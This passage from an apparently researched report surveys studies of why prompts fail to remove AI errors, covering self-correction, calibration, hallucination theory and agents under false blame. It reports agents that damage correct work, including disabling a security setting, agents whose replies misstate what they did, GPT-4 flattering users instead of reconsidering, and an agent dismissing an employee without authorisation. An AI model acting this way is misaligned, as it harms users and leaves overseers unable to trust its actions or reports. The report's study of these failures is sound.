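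The improved prompt told the model to state a confidence of 0.85 if one passage clearly settled the question, and less if there was some ambiguity. This reduced the overconfidence and improved the score to 0.241 (lower is better). But the model would have scored 0.216 if it had given the same confidence for every answer, equal to its overall accuracy of 68.4%. On financial formulas, the model did slightly better than such a constant, with 0.129 against 0.134.

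### When users learned to prompt better

People's own prompting made a real difference in one experiment. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes a December 2023 experiment in which participants used an image generator to copy a target picture as closely as they could. The 1,893 people in the final sample each wrote at least ten prompts and saw the result every time. Some used DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without knowing which they had.

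DALL-E 3 users got closer to the target than DALL-E 2 users, by about 0.19 standard deviations, and wrote prompts that were 24% longer. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts on DALL-E 3 produced about half of the gain. The other half came from people adapting their prompts to the better model, so a company that upgrades its model but keeps its old prompts may miss part of the benefit.

This result concerns half of the difference between two models, which was small to begin with, not half of all errors. The participants also had the right answer in front of them and could see after each attempt what was still missing, whereas someone who asks a model for a legal opinion has nothing to compare it with. In a second experiment, 1,857 people designed logos from a short brief with no target to match, and adapting the prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from the better model.

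Automatic rewriting did not reliably replace the users' own efforts. When GPT-4 revised people's prompts before they reached DALL-E 3, the gain in the copying task shrank substantially, while the logos improved slightly. Adding attractive detail can help a designer, but it hinders someone who wants one particular picture.

### Putting one agent in charge of safety

Instructions can also assign roles. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied teams of Claude models that wrote software together. In one task, a coordinating agent and eight programming agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening condition. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. The test group had 28 cases among 100 patients, so catching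 95% meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each. Discharging the other 73 at $500 each brings the average to $1,445.

A single agent tended to favour catching the cases more than teams did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught a share of cases 59 percentage points below the single agent's, but with Sonnet 4.6 the gap was only about 1 point. Agents in teams mostly kept to their own part of the program, and were less likely to test the whole program or fix a danger they found.

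The researchers then had the coordinator make one programming agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any file. All the programming agents could already edit files, so this only required a change to the prompts. It raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points on average, roughly to the level of a single agent. Adding a written safety specification increased the gain to about 32 points. Telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap with a single agent.

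A 26-point effect is large for a change of instructions, but it was uneven. The safety lead alone worked less reliably with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, and it helped inconsistently in a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation. All the teams used Claude models. A program that catches more sepsis cases also treats more people and costs more, so the new instructions changed which of two conflicting goals the teams favoured. Srinivasan and colleagues did not show that a lead helps agents with a calculation they get wrong.

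### Which errors a prompt can reach

Even a clear instruction fails when the model can't reliably carry it out. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports how often GPT-4o, now long outdated, followed instructions given one at a time. It always added a title or avoided commas when asked, but it wrote the requested number of sentences only 73% of the time. In programming tasks, it always included the required licence notice but followed the rule on variable name length 79% of the time. An instruction like "write six sentences" is already clear, so rewording it would probably not help much.

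Prompts are most useful for errors that arise because the model lacked something the user could have written down:

| Missing from the prompt | Example of a fix | Why it can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| The required format | Ask for the answer in a fixed sentence | Compliance drops when there are many rules |
| A rule or definition | State which deductions come before tax | A partial explanation can make results worse |
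| The goal, or who is responsible | Put one agent in charge of safety | The effect differs between models and tasks |

Changes to the prompt mostly leave errors that occur when the model already has what it needs. Grok's average error stayed at $28.93 after it received the formulas. In the handbook test, Claude Opus 4.8 mistook an analyst for the finance controller even after looking up the user profiles, and the pass rate of Toloka's agents was only about nine points higher when they searched the policy. Arithmetic mistakes, misapplied definitions and forgotten updates to related records are also errors of this kind. An instruction or a request to check the work can make some of them rarer, but the user should still expect to see them.

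A user can often tell the two groups apart by trying to write the sentence that was missing from the prompt. For the payroll, it might be "subtract retirement contributions before tax", but no such sentence was missing for the analyst's expense.

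## Does it help to tell the model to check or correct its work?

When a prompt already contains everything the model needs, the obvious next step is to ask the model to check its work. Whether this helps depends mostly on what information the model has for the check. It may only have its own answer to reread, it may be able to run the work and see what fails, or a user may tell it that something is wrong. Rereading helps mainly when an answer is easy to check, and a complaint without evidence often does more harm than good.

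### Repaired answers and spoiled ones

A recheck can repair wrong answers but also spoil right ones, so it raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils. If a model starts with accuracy a, repairs a share r of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its new accuracy is a + (1 − a)r − as. The table shows the effect of the same recheck on 1,000 answers from four imaginary models, with r at 30% and s at 5%.

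| Right at first | Repaired | Spoiled | Right after the recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 120 | 30 | 690 |
| 800 | 60 | 40 | 820 |
| 900 | 30 | 45 | 885 |
| 960 | 12 | 48 | 924 |

A more accurate model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to spoil. With these rates, a recheck stops improving accuracy once the model is right about 86% of the time. In general, the repair rate r must be more than a/(1 − a) times the spoiling rate s, which is 9 times for a model that is right 90% of the time. Claude Fable 5 completed 97.7% of the tasks in the WorkBench office, so a recheck there would have to repair failures at more than 42 times the rate at which it spoiled successes. On the company-handbook test, where the same model passed 36.2% of runs, a recheck with a much lower ratio of r to s could still help.

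### Rereading with no new information

Early tests mostly found that models became less accurate when told to review their work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4, now long outdated, solve grade-school maths problems, review its answers and answer again. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Earlier studies had reported gains, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which prevented it from changing a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-4 reached 97.5% with this method, but the method only works when the correct answers are already known, and then the model isn't needed.

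Another reported gain came from a weak first prompt. In one writing task, the earlier researchers had explained the requirements more fully when asking for a revision than in the original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the first draft scored 81.8%, and revising it lowered the score to 75.1%. A user who plans to follow up with "check that you have included every item" may therefore do better to ask for every item in the first prompt.

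Newer tests show more benefit from self-correction where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without outside help. The largest gains came on logic puzzles in which the model must find true and false values that satisfy a long formula. Finding these values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula part by part. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% without changing any right answers to wrong ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 97% to 100%.

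On expert-level multiple-choice questions, revising its answers raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 34.2% to 35.4%, apparently a gain of two questions out of 161. It corrected about 16% of its wrong answers and changed about 27% of its right answers to wrong ones. The score still rose because the model had started with nearly twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Weaker models gained more on these questions, but a model that gets 11% right has few right answers to lose, even if it changes its answers almost at random.

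In *MatSciBench* (2025), five models without built-in reasoning reviewed their own answers to materials science questions, improving 233 and worsening 342. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had criticised a fault that did not exist. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it. Accuracy fell most on the easy questions, as expected, because more of those answers were right to begin with.

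Models with built-in reasoning already reread some of their work before they reply. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined eight of them on maths problems and found that their final accuracy depended mainly on their first answer. Later checking added little, and the models did more of it on easy problems than on hard ones. Telling such a model to double-check may therefore help as little as telling it to think step by step.

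### Why a review misses the mistake

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) divides self-correction into detecting an error, locating it and correcting it. The first two steps seem hard in documents as well as exam questions. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, and had the same model review them. A single review in the original session found 28% of the errors. A second review in that session found 23%, and a review in a new session, where the model saw only the document, found 27%. The reviews found at most half of the factual errors, and fewer than a fifth of the errors that would make the work unsuitable for its intended setting.

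This is a small study by one person, and some of its records can't be verified. Software matched the model's findings to the planted errors by line number and keywords, so it may have missed some valid findings. Still, the study gives reason to doubt the common advice to start a new chat for the review. On a score that also counts false alarms, reviewing in a new session clearly beat a second review in the old session, but it did not reliably beat the first review in the old session.

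Models criticise a mistake more readily when it seems to come from outside their own reasoning. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, put a wrong step, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to audit it. In other runs, they presented the identical step as a user's message, a tool's output or an entry in the model's memory. In ten of twelve set-ups, the most effective of these labels raised the rate at which the model explicitly rejected the step by 23 to 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4's rejection rate on maths, for example, rose from 53% to 93%.

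The final answers did not become more accurate, because the models often worked out the right answer anyway without mentioning the wrong step. The trick could still help someone who wants to see the errors in a model's reasoning. But Chen and colleagues knew which step was wrong and presented only that step, whereas a user would have to guess. Most of the models they tested are also out of date.

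### Running the work and seeing what breaks

An error message gives the model new information. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can help with office work, using 200 practical tasks from a national computer exam in China. A typical task requires 5 to 15 changes to a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, and software marks the result against 20 to 70 criteria. In one condition, the model wrote a program to make all the changes in a single pass and never saw it run. In the other, it worked as an agent that could run its program, read the errors and try again.

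GPT-5.5 earned 36.2% of the marks in a single pass and 68.8% as an agent in OpenAI's Codex. The share of tasks on which its code ran without crashing rose from 57% to 99%. Claude Opus 4.7's share of the marks rose from 36.6% to 53.0% in Claude Code. Lv and colleagues warn against attributing the whole gain to feedback, because the agents also had more tools, including direct control of the Office programs.

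The agents gained least where a result could be wrong without the program crashing. Claude Opus 4.7 more than doubled its PowerPoint score but gained less than a point in Word, where many marks depend on exact fonts, styles and page settings. In one Word task, its single-pass attempt had built a footer by hand instead of using the built-in template the task required. A program that does this runs without producing an error message the model could learn from. After Codex had fixed the crashes, nearly all of its remaining losses were faults of this kind, according to the researchers' rough automatic classification.

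On 23 of the 200 tasks, Codex scored lower after repeated repairs than the single pass did, and in some of these cases it had corrupted a document that already worked. The repairs clearly helped on average, and some of the 23 lower scores may be due to chance because the two conditions were separate attempts.

### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

Users who doubt an answer often say so without giving a reason. *Certainty robustness* (Saadat and Nemzer, 2026) tested two such messages on 200 maths and reasoning questions. Each model answered once, and the researchers sent each message as a separate reply to that answer. The table shows three of the four models, all since replaced.

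| Model | Right at first | Right after "Are you sure?" | Right after "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 (7 repaired, 2 spoiled) | 166 (11 repaired, 14 spoiled) |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 (6 repaired, 72 spoiled) | 114 (11 repaired, 30 spoiled) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 (10 repaired, 9 spoiled) | 49 (11 repaired, 93 spoiled) |

The number of wrong answers corrected hardly varied, but the number of right answers made wrong ranged from 2 to 93. The safer wording also depended on the model, and a user could not have known in advance which to choose. "Are you sure?" did no harm to Claude Sonnet 4.5 but made half of GPT-5.2's right answers wrong, while "You are wrong!" did far more harm to Claude than to GPT-5.2.

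GPT-5.2 looks much steadier in another test. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) challenged 14 models on facts, explanations and advice in fields such as health, law and history. GPT-5.2 abandoned its original claim in only 0.8% of its replies, the lowest rate of the 14. The kind of question may explain the difference, because a model can restate a familiar fact more easily than it can redo a long calculation. GPT-5.2 had also helped to write the questions. The test did not score whether the original claims were true, so GPT-5.2 may have kept some claims that were wrong.

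The 14 models validated the user in 85% of replies, for example by praising or agreeing with them, but kept the original claim in 65%. They apologised in a third of replies, and in 59% of those the claim stayed the same. They replaced the claim with a different one in only 1.5% of all replies. An apology therefore doesn't show that the model has corrected anything, but a user can check by comparing the new answer with the old one.

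A challenge works much better when it contains the right answer. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 trivia questions that a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, had got wrong twice in a row. Asking again, for up to five turns in total, corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Stating the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%, depending on the phrasing. In the wider experiment, a plausible wrong answer from the user also turned many right answers wrong. The model seemed to follow whatever answer the user supplied, which only helps if the user already knows the right one. One sentence of text retrieved by a search corrected 67% to 76% of such errors if it contained the answer, and at most 12% by the main scoring method if it did not.

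Larger models may reconsider more carefully than the one Tran tested. Tran also picked questions on which the model had already repeated its error, so the selection partly explains the low repair rates. But users most need help with these stable errors.

### Consultants who argued with GPT-4

Models sometimes defend an answer when users question it. Walsh, in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, describes *GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts. When the consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 first produced more statistics in its favour. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its efforts, but didn't change the recommendation. When they raised further doubts, it used a wider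 mix of arguments and appeals, which the researchers compare to a sales pitch.

GPT-4 is long outdated, and Walsh does not report how often the model was wrong when it defended its answers. Some of the consultants' objections may have been mistaken. A model can also find arguments for nearly any position on an investment choice, but not on a maths problem, which may be why GPT-4 defended its answers while newer models gave up correct ones in Saadat and Nemzer's test. Neither response gives a consultant good evidence of whether the original answer was right. The researchers advise people to check facts outside the chat.

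### Damage after a false accusation

An agent that gives in to a mistaken complaint can change files and services as well as its answer. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 365 tasks in six fields. Each scored run starts from correct work that the agent has either just finished or taken over with a record of the reasons for it. The agent is then told, in a message or a project file, that this work caused a later problem. The claim is false, but the agent cannot reach the system that holds the facts to disprove it, so it should leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence. Software measures the harm by replaying later events, such as 60 secure connections to a website, and counting how many fail.

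In that website task, an infrastructure leader blames an approved security certificate setting for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that it had no replacement certificate and that removing the setting would disable secure connections, but it removed the setting anyway. Three other models kept the setting and asked the provider to check.

The table shows how often seven of the 14 models accepted at least part of the blame, and how often they damaged the work. All of them ran in Claude Code.

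| Model | Accepted the blame | Damaged correct work |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work more than three times as often as it accepted the blame, so its replies, like the success reports of Toloka's agents, are not a reliable account of what it did. The software around the model also affected the results. Grok 4.5's damage rate rose to 43.1% in a different harness. Agents made less use of the available evidence when they had just done the work themselves, although the average harm in those tasks was slightly lower.

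One written rule required agents not to undo or delete verified work unless they could point to new evidence in the workspace that anyone could check. It cut the share of runs with damage from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 across four harnesses. The best software block on destructive actions did only slightly better, at 10.8%. Few of the other prompt-level fixes that researchers have tested had nearly as large an effect.

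But every accusation in these tasks is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would spoil no work and get a perfect harm score. At a real company, some complaints are justified, and the evidence for them may also be in a system the agent can't see. Mao and colleagues suggest adding justified accusations, which would show how many real faults the rule leaves uncorrected.

### When the mistake is in the request

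An explicit request to check does help when the error is in the user's own message. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) put false statements adapted from exam questions into requests in five languages, without asking for a check. For example, a student might ask for search terms about the claim that sunspots increase every hundred years, when the real cycle is about eleven years. Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, objected to the false statement in 65.3% of their replies to such requests. They generally objected more often when the prompt asked whether the statement was true, so they sometimes left out a correction they could have made.

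The objections were also easy to overlook. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which only two or three contained an objection. In 29.4% of all replies, the model mixed its objection with praise or agreement, usually putting the agreement first. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers rated the false statements as inaccurate only 46.7% of the time after reading an outright refutation, and 28.7% of the time after a hedged one. The participants thought they were judging the suggested search terms, so some may have skimmed the rest, as a busy user might.

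The researchers also tried starting the model's reply with "Wait a minute". Models then objected more often, and in English some objected as often as they did when asked directly. They also objected to some true statements. Most chat products don't let users write the start of the reply, but a user can ask whether the facts in a request are right before asking for anything else.

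## Why do prompts leave so many errors in place?

A prompt changes a model's input but not its weights. Researchers have proposed at least five reasons why this often isn't enough to remove errors. Several can be true at once, but they lead to different predictions about which errors a prompt can remove.

| Proposed cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | Rewording does nothing, but supplying the fact helps |
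| Training rewarded guessing | Models answer when they should decline, even if the prompt says that mistakes are costly |
| The model can't tell when it is wrong | A request to flag doubtful points misses many errors |
| The information is in the model but does not affect its answer | A direct question or a change inside the model sometimes brings out the right answer |
| The task is ambiguous or the answer key is wrong | Good models keep failing, whatever the prompt says |

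### Facts the model never learned

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the researchers, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pre-training produces such errors even if every statement in the training text is true. Its proof links writing valid statements to the simpler task of telling valid statements from wrong ones.

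They imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, and are therefore valid, while the other half are wrong statements picked at random. The model takes the test by accepting every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Its mistakes on this test set a minimum for its error rate when it writes:

e ≥ 2m − V/E − δ

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| e | The share of the model's own output that is wrong |
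| m | The share of test statements that the model sorts wrongly |
| V | The number of valid statements |
| E | The number of wrong statements (the model accepts a statement if its probability is above 1/E) |
| δ | The gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training text they make up |

The factor of 2 follows from the two ways of failing the test, one of which is to accept a wrong statement. Each wrong statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, but a model that accepts it writes it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that share.

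The other way is to reject valid statements. Only half the test comes from the training text, so these statements make up twice as large a share of the training text as of the test. The total probability the model gives to all rejected statements is within δ of their share of the training text. Each valid statement among them gets at most 1/E, so together the valid ones get at most V/E. The rest must go to wrong statements.

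A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 20% of the test and δ is 2%, at least about 37.5% of its answers will be wrong. Pre-training tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

A second bound covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. For these, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. This draws on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared at all. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, a model should get about 20% or more wrong right after pre-training. The exact bound subtracts some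 small terms, and is about 18% with 100 million training examples and a δ of zero.

### Objections to the theory

These bounds apply only to the model that pre-training produces. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program with a database of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it said "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) disagrees, arguing that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some hallucination and that grading only amplifies it. The database program shows that errors are avoidable in principle, but it avoids them by declining to answer almost everything a professional would ask.

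The theory has more trouble explaining invented references, the error that lawyers and consultants know best. Published works are usually mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training text, and the second bound predicts few errors. Models have nevertheless invented many references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the paper, raises this problem. It replies that the bound is only a minimum, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. That is plausible, but it means that facts seen only once do not explain the false citations in court filings or in Deloitte's report.

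There may also be no single explanation for all hallucinations. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) had already argued against putting errors with different causes into one category. Given identical instructions each time, a model sometimes named the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one. The researchers separate such arbitrary errors from consistent ones, which a model may have learned from false statements in its training data. The theory puts both kinds into a single set, though the paper that presents it also discusses bad data and poorly suited models as separate causes.

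The prediction about prompts holds up well for isolated facts. In Tran's test, asking again corrected almost none of the model's repeated errors, while a retrieved sentence containing the answer corrected most of them. But missing facts can't explain all errors at work, because agents in the company-handbook test often failed even though they had the rules and the records.

### Exams that reward a guess

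After pre-training, developers refine their models and compare them on public tests. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth may give partial credit. On those nine, an answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes a different scoring rule, which states a confidence threshold t in the question itself. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version misprints this as 2.) At 60% confidence, answering then has an expected score of 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so the model should decline.

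| Chance of being right | Expected points, plain grading | Expected points, threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | −2.6 |
| 60% | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Two older OpenAI models rank differently depending on the scoring rule. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it gave almost four times as many wrong answers. If each right answer gains one point and each wrong answer loses one point, o4-mini scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

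The same incentive can discourage a developer from adding a safeguard. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and decline if the two answers disagreed. This cut the number of errors but also lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%.

These results show that common tests reward guessing, but not that the tests caused models to guess. GPT-5-mini declined 63% of the questions, even though its developer publishes scores on several of the same tests.

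### Why stating the rule is weaker than training on it

A user could copy the threshold rule into a prompt. To follow it, the model would have to estimate its chance of being right and decline to answer if that fell below the threshold, even if training has made it inclined to answer. If it guesses anyway, the penalty described in the prompt doesn't change its weights, whereas a penalty in training does, which makes similar guesses less likely in future.

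Stating the rule has some effect on frontier models. Kalai and colleagues tested it on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all since replaced. When a wrong answer lost one point, stating the rule raised all four scores, with GPT-5's average rising from 0.05 to 0.18 points per question. The models also declined to answer more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

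Other models hardly responded to penalties for wrong answers. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, many of them small, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered almost every question, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

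The researchers then applied the rule outside the model, using each model's stated confidence and the known penalty to decide which answers to count. On a very hard set of questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty. Its stated confidence therefore contained useful information that the model did not use in its own decisions. All ten models still scored below zero because they were often confident in wrong answers.

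When a prompt sets a threshold for answering and the model declines more often, it may be reacting to the wording instead of the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of declined questions from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the share by less than one point. Someone who tested only one threshold could mistake the effect of the wording for the models weighing the risk. The models responded little to the threshold even when the prompt stated the probability that an answer was correct.

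Training a model to follow a confidence target can work better than only stating the target in the prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model with a different target in each prompt. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. A model that had the same starting point but received ordinary training hardly changed when its prompts stated the same targets. This is the most direct evidence that the training matters, not just the prompt.

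An earlier attempt at such training had failed, and He and colleagues explain why. In a common training method, the model tries each question several times. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides the difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If half the attempts are right and half are wrong, the results are +1 and −1 whether a mistake loses one point or nine, so changing the penalty does not change what the model learns. The researchers fixed this by removing the division, and they also scaled the rewards so that the largest penalties would not dominate.

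When the prompt set the highest target, 90% accuracy, the trained model still reached only 81%. Moon also trained a small model on stated thresholds, but it did not consistently follow thresholds that were not in its training data. Neither study included a frontier model.

### "Flag anything you are unsure of"

A request to flag doubtful points works only if the model assigns lower confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Calibration doesn't guarantee this. A model is calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. A model that is right 80% of the time and states 80% confidence for every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find its mistakes.

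Some frontier models do well on calibration tests. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. On the Brier score, where lower is better, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and a person with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105. Guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Five of the models did worse, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, which scored 0.367.

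The human comparison used one volunteer. No model could be expected to answer a quarter of the questions, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. A model can probably recognise such a question more easily than it can find a mistake in its own work.

Confidence is less dependable in other tests, and the same number can mean different things for different models. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked models to read values from charts:

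| Model | Average stated confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |

A user who saw 98% confidence from either of the first two models could not tell that one was wrong about five times as often as the other. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the best-calibrated models in the multiple-choice test, so good calibration on one kind of task may not carry over to another.

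A model can be far too optimistic about work at the limit of its ability. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list unsolved geometry problems that it had at least a 50% chance of solving. It gave itself an average chance of 62% on the 87 problems that remained after checks, but it solved nine, or 10%. Solving nine open problems is remarkable, but a mathematician who relied on the forecasts would have expected about 54 solutions.

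The model solved four of the 17 problems it gave at least a 75% chance of solving, and five of the other 70, so its estimates were useful for choosing what to try first but not for predicting success. The design probably exaggerates the model's optimism, because the model picked its own problems, and a list of the problems that look easiest will include many that are harder than they look.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models judge the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either did not help predict whether an answer was right or was higher for wrong answers. This is only one unusual task, but it shows that a precise-looking confidence figure can be useless.

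A model may also be confident in its answer to a question that can't be answered. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) treats doubt about the answer and doubt about the question as separate reasons to decline, and finds that a measure of one cannot replace a measure of the other. Asking a model to flag uncertain answers may therefore miss cases where the files don't contain enough information to answer the question. A user could ask the model to flag both, but the study does not show how well that would work.

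Flags can help a reviewer decide where to start, but the parts without flags still need checking.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Sometimes a model seems to have the information it needs and still gives the wrong answer. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B appeared to detect 65 of the hazards, or 45%.

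The researchers then trained a probe, a simple program that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a case and predicts whether doctors labelled the case a hazard. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time.

If a model has internal information about a hazard it missed, changing its activations (the numbers it computes internally) might get that information into its answer. The best of four methods computed the average difference in activations between hazards the model had caught and those it had missed, then added a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model wrote. At the highest strength, this corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards (24%) and disrupted 4 of the 65 correct detections (6%). At a lower strength, it corrected five and disrupted five, no better than a change in a random direction. Another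 method identified 3,695 internal features associated with hazards, but strengthening the top 20 had no effect on the model's answers.

Part of the apparent gap came from the scoring software, which looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed advice to contact the patient's doctor. A better version raised the model's measured detection rate from 45% to 73%, so the model had probably detected about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Some of the 19 corrections may only have changed the phrasing.

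The probe's success is also less striking than it first appears. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from cases a doctor wrote for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages. A probe that detected only writing style would have ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. The probe also reached 96% at the first layer it read, before the model had done most of its processing, so it may have relied largely on the words in the message. A probe can succeed because the input contains the relevant information, even if the model has not identified the danger to the patient.

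Stated confidence may have a similar problem. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models contain a well-calibrated internal signal of their accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. A model that writes "95% sure" may therefore contain a better estimate of its chance of being right, which the user cannot see.

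If a model has information that doesn't reach its answer, a more direct question should sometimes bring it out. It did in Greenblatt's work and in the tests of false statements, where models were more likely to point out a problem when asked about it. A prompt can help with these errors if the user asks about the right thing. Both studies of internal signals required access to the model's internals, which most users don't have. Basu and colleagues also tested only small models, so their 24% result is weak evidence of how the same methods would perform in a frontier model.

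### Errors that belong to the task

Some recorded errors arise because the question has more than one reasonable reading. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. A prompt can fix this only if someone who knows the intended meaning includes it. Telling the model to be careful or think harder doesn't help, because the input still doesn't specify which phones the user means.

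A wrong answer key is worse, because a model can pass only by giving the same wrong answer. A better prompt could even lower the score by leading the model to the right answer. The many suspect keys in Toloka's study suggest that wrong keys can account for a large share of the errors that seem to persist despite better prompts.

Smaller, more careful studies also contain defective tasks. Sánchez found that two of 41 questions about financial documents were defective when checked against their sources, and that several of the study's conclusions depended on how the software graded answers. Khaitan and colleagues removed five of 92 geometry problems because they had no clear true-or-false statement or left out a condition. The model had "solved" two of these by exploiting the missing conditions, without answering the question the mathematicians meant to ask. A careless request at work could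 similarly get a technically correct but useless answer.

### Which cause fits which error?

The errors described earlier in the report have different likely causes:

| Error | Likely cause | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Invented references | A missing or poorly stored fact, plus a habit of answering anyway | Published works usually appear many times in training text |
| GPT-5.5 dismisses an employee without authorisation | Training that rewards finishing the task | The model had searched for the authorisation and found none, so it did not lack information |
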